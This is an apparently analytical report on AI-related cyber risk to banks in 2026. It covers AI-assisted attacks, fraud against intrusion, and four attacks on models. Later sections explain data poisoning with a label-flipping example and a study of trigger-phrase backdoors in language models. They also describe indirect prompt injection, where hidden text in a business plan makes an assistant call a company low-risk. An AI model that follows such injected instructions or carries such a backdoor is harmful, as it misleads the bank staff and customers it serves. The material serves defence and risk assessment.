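For much of 2026, the clearest change was in the number of patches. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Up to this point, AI may have been helping people who fix software more than those who attack it, though every fix still makes work for the banks that have to install it.

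Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This does not necessarily contradict Horne, because the agency said none of the weaknesses under attack were new. Attackers were apparently using AI to find old weaknesses faster, and had not yet made much use of the many newly discovered flaws. The agency added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

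This is the best support so far for the view that ordinary IT controls mostly suffice, but it applies only to attacks the NCSC knew about. The agency found that the attackers' AI tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and warned that future tools might be stealthier. Stealthier attacks would be less likely to appear in its evidence.

The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. This is close to what Treasury's participants had predicted, which was that AI would at first help mainly with less sophisticated malware. They seem to have been right about how most criminals would use AI for the first two and a half years, but the Zero Energy result suggests that the prediction will not hold for much longer.

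The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, the day the institute published that result. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Neither measure is new, but a bank that takes 20 days to patch would have to do so dozens of times faster to follow the advice.

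Four days later, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explained that the FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order. The FBI named government and law enforcement among the targets but did not identify the agencies or the attackers. Its warning is good evidence that the attacks are real and widespread, but not of how much harm they have done to banks.

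Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that AI would favour attackers for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. This fits the patching problem well, because a bank whose AI makes a mistake may lock customers out of their accounts, while an attacker can usually try again. Treasury's first judgement therefore looks right about the direction, even if nobody has measured the size of the advantage. The second also holds up fairly well, provided banks do not assume they can keep their old timetables.

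### Is intrusion or fraud the greater danger?

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of leading US banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was releasing under tight control. Anthropic had said the model could cripple parts of the internet, including major financial institutions. The meeting covered the risk of AI-powered attacks on banks' systems and ways to prevent them, according to Axios' *AI's threat to your money*.

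Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued in *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks* that the meeting's agenda was too narrow. She considered fraud the more immediate problem because it needs only AI that is already widely available. A fraudster who persuades a customer to send money doesn't have to break into the bank, and many of the bank's safeguards don't apply because the customer authorised the payment. She also argued that steady losses across millions of transactions are easy to overlook until the total is large.

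Her headline overstates her argument. She called the concern about Mythos justified and described fraud as a "parallel" threat, no greater than cyber risk. She wanted regulators to bring the banks together about fraud as well. Her case for urgency is strong, since deception was already the main kind of successful attack in Treasury's interviews. Her forecast of trillions of dollars in losses is much weaker, because she gave no calculation for it.

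Axios, by contrast, wrote that everyday fraud was a growing concern but that attacks on financial infrastructure were the bigger threat. The best argument for this is that a scam usually empties one account at a time, whereas an attack on a payment system or a core provider could cut off many banks' customers at once. Officials outside the United States were worried too. Martin reported in September that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, was among those who had voiced concern about AI and cybersecurity.

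Whether fraud or intrusion is the greater danger depends partly on who is judging. A bank trying to reduce next year's losses probably has more to gain from stopping fraud, which is frequent and already costly. Regulators have to worry about rare events that no single bank can contain, so it made sense for Bessent and Powell to start with intrusion, especially since AI-assisted attacks rose a few months later. The two dangers also overlap. Treasury cited Verizon's finding that thieves most often take personal information when they breach a financial institution, and criminals often use that information to commit fraud.

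## Attacks on financial institutions' own AI systems

Criminals can use AI to write phishing emails or break into networks, and they can also attack the AI that a bank runs. The FSSCC paper calls the use of AI in an attack "adversarial usage" and manipulating a model so that it misjudges "adversarial machine learning". Manipulating a model doesn't necessarily require AI. For example, a loan applicant who knows which answers raise a lender's automated score can do it with an ordinary application form.

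Treasury argued that AI systems are more exposed than ordinary software to attacks on data, because their behaviour depends on the data used to train and test them. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a rule such as "hold any transfer above $10,000 to a new payee", and an attacker has to change the code to change the rule. A fraud model derives its rules from past records, so an attacker can change the rules by changing the records. Test data matters because the bank uses it to decide whether the model is good enough to use. False data can also mislead ordinary software, but a false account balance usually affects one account, while a false training record can influence many later decisions.

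### Four ways to attack a model

Treasury sorted the attacks into four categories:

| Attack | What the attacker touches | What the attacker gains | Banking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data, or the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) | A model that works badly or gives the output the attacker wants | A fraud detector stops flagging one kind of theft |
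| Data leakage during inference | Only the queries, while the model is in use | Confidential data | A bank's chatbot reveals another customer's account details |
| Evasion | The input that the model judges | A favourable decision on that input | An automated lender approves a loan it should refuse |
| Model extraction | Only the queries, usually a great many | A working copy of the model | A fraud ring copies a bank's fraud detector and looks for its blind spots |

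Debevoise described a loan applicant who manipulates how they present their data to an AI system. In evasion, the applicant exploits knowledge of how the model responds to obtain a result that a human overseer would not have approved, whereas an applicant who simply invents a salary commits ordinary fraud.

Treasury's statement that evasion attackers "corrupt a model" by giving it a strategic input is misleading, because they alter the input and leave the model unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of these attacks (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025 edition), places evasion after training has finished. This affects how a bank recovers. After poisoning, it has to find the bad data and retrain, or go back to an older version of the model, whereas after evasion the older version may well make the same mistake. One remedy for evasion is to train the model on manipulated examples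 labeled with the correct answers, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a lender might misjudge more honest applicants.

A model can leak data without outputting it directly, because attackers can sometimes work out that a particular person's record was in the training data. If a bank had trained the model only on borrowers who defaulted, this would reveal that the person had defaulted. Leaks can also come from documents that an AI system retrieves while answering, so Debevoise advised banks to apply their usual information walls and permissions to everything the system can access.

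Model extraction produces an inexact copy, but one that performs about as well as the original is enough for many purposes. Vassilev and colleagues say extraction is often a step towards another attack. Researchers have evaded a commercial email filter by training their own imitation of it and using what they learned against the real one. Banks can limit how many queries a user makes, though determined attackers can get around such limits. Some evasion methods need no copy and fewer than 1,000 queries. A lender should notice 1,000 loan applications from the same source, but 1,000 card payments would be much easier to miss.

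### How false labels can hide a fraud

Suppose a bank's training data contains 40 large transfers to new payees, each made just after a password reset, and investigators have labelled 30 of them as fraudulent. A simple model estimates the fraud rate for this pattern as 75%. The bank sends an alert whenever the estimate is above 50%, so it catches the next such payment.

An attacker then relabels 25 of the 30 frauds as legitimate. Only 5 of the 40 payments are still labeled as fraud, so the retrained model estimates the rate at 12.5%. This is far below the threshold, so the alerts stop, although the payments are as likely to be fraudulent as before.

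Real fraud models weigh many signals, so the effect would rarely be this clear-cut. But the small number of records is realistic. A Northeastern University professor said in PYMNTS's *NIST Says Defending AI Systems From Cyberattacks ‘Hasn’t Been Solved’* that attackers can mount poisoning attacks by controlling "a few dozen training samples".

The change would also be hard to notice. If the bank had 100,000 fraud records, the 25 false labels would be 0.025% of them, and the model's overall accuracy would barely change. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that degrades a whole model, but that poisoning aimed at a few cases is notoriously hard to defend against. The bank could test this payment pattern separately, but if the attacker had altered the test labels too, the test would score the poisoned model's wrong answers as correct.

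More data helps in this example. With 4,000 payments, 3,000 of them fraudulent, 25 false labels would lower the estimate only from 75% to about 74.4%. Small banks are therefore more exposed if they train only on their own few records. The shared pool of fraud data that Treasury suggested would reduce the effect of a few false labels, but an attacker who corrupted the pool could affect every bank that trained on it. Treasury wanted "appropriate and necessary safeguards" for the pool but did not specify them.

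### Evidence of real attacks

Treasury relied on the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The taxonomy is good evidence of what researchers have done, but much weaker evidence of what criminals are doing. Treasury reported that a few of the institutions it interviewed had started to examine and model these attacks. It also wrote that effective attacks against AI systems were "expanding", but it described no such attack on a bank.

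Bank representatives told Treasury that most successful attacks had relied on deception, which suggests that attacks on AI models were rare in late 2023. But if only a few institutions had begun to model the threat, most were probably not looking hard for it. A poisoned fraud detector keeps running, so the bank sees only higher fraud losses, which could have many other causes.

In their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues document three real poisoning attacks, all outside banking. They consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. In 2016, users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others submitted altered ransomware samples to a virus-sharing platform so that a malware-detection service would misclassify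 the ransomware. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could supply. A bank that regularly retrains its fraud model on recent payments has a similar weakness, although its investigators normally have some control over the labels.

Real evasion attacks have been cruder than many of those studied in research. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 manipulated samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. Vassilev and colleagues also classify the use of masks and deepfakes against face recognition as evasion, which includes some of the impersonation banks already face. A bank should probably test its models against simple manipulations before mathematically optimised ones.

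### Poisoning a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents across the model sizes tested. Earlier research generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

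With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Controlling 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of similar length.

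In the fraud example, more data weakened the attack, probably because the extra payments showed the same pattern with the correct labels. Clean text, however, almost never contains an attacker's chosen trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger. A bank therefore can't assume that a large training set protects it against this kind of hidden behaviour, which researchers call a backdoor.

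The result has limits. Anthropic described the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and making a model output gibberish is much easier than making it give a subtly wrong credit assessment. The largest model in the study was also small by 2026 standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

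Few banks train a language model from scratch, so the study's experiments on fine-tuning are more relevant to them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Treasury found that many midsize and large banks did this with some of their models. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to make a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, but only when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. The researchers cautioned that it is less clear how easily a real attacker could gain access to a fine-tuning dataset.

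### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. Treasury does not name this attack in its own part of the report, and the FSSCC annex mentions it in only one sentence, without explaining it.

The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. A loan officer might ask an AI assistant to summarise an applicant's business plan that contains a hidden sentence telling the assistant to describe the company as low-risk. The assistant may treat that sentence as a command, and the loan officer, who has done nothing unusual, may see only a favourable summary. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the system. In direct prompt injection,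 the attacker types the instructions into the system.

Treasury defines evasion as a strategic input that produces a desired output, which is broad enough to cover some prompt injection. The definition still leaves out the most awkward part for a bank, that an outsider can take over a trusted employee's request. The omission is odd because several institutions had told Treasury that they used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. If an attacker can alter one of those documents, the bank's own system will add the attacker's instructions to the prompt. The industry was aware of the problem. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) has a separate section on indirect prompt injection.

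The omission mattered less in late 2023 than it does now, because most of the banks were limiting generative AI to low-risk tasks. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, but an agent, which can take actions such as sending emails or running code, could forward confidential files or carry out the attacker's task itself.

Filters and special training reduce the risk, but Vassilev and colleagues found that no current defence gives full protection. They suggest that designers assume some prompt injections will succeed and limit the damage, for example by giving the model that reads outside documents fewer permissions than the one that acts. For a bank, this would mean that software reading a customer's attachment should not also be able to release a payment.

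### Insiders, vendors and their suppliers

Poisoning is much easier for someone who already has access. Treasury warned that trusted insiders are more likely to have direct access to AI systems and be able to harm them. In the invented example, a dishonest fraud investigator could change the 25 labels during routine work. An outsider would first have to break into the network, though AI has made such break-ins easier.

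Treasury's main advice was to give AI systems at least the same protection as other IT, and to extend data security to training and test data, which banks might have "overlooked as low risk". Debevoise added practical measures, including restricting access to important datasets, logging changes to them and keeping earlier versions of models. Staff who reviewed the log would see that someone had relabelled 25 frauds. An earlier version would help only if the bank had saved it before the poisoning.

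These controls don't reach data that a bank never holds. Many of the institutions bought at least some of their AI for security or fraud detection, and many noted that their vendors relied on vendors of their own. Treasury suggested that banks ask suppliers to:

- disclose where their products use AI, and give notice of changes
- explain how they manage their data and models
- describe their security practices, including how they patch flaws
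- identify any models they have taken from other companies.

These questions are sensible, but a vendor can only pass on what it knows. Vassilev and colleagues report that some backdoors survive both fine-tuning and safety training, and that buyers can't inspect a model's weights for flaws as they often can with open-source code. A vendor could therefore answer every question honestly and still supply a compromised model. The "nutrition labels" that Treasury proposed would show where training data came from, but not whether anyone had tampered with it. If a publisher posts a digital fingerprint of its dataset, a buyer can check that nobody has changed the data since, but not that it was clean to begin with.

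Two years later, firms still had trouble getting answers from vendors. At Treasury's April 2026 roundtable, several firms said that vendors may adopt AI tools without notifying them, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Participants also said they had little control over risks from their vendors' suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers. They asked for industry standards and certification of AI supply chains, which could spare small banks from investigating companies they have no contract with.
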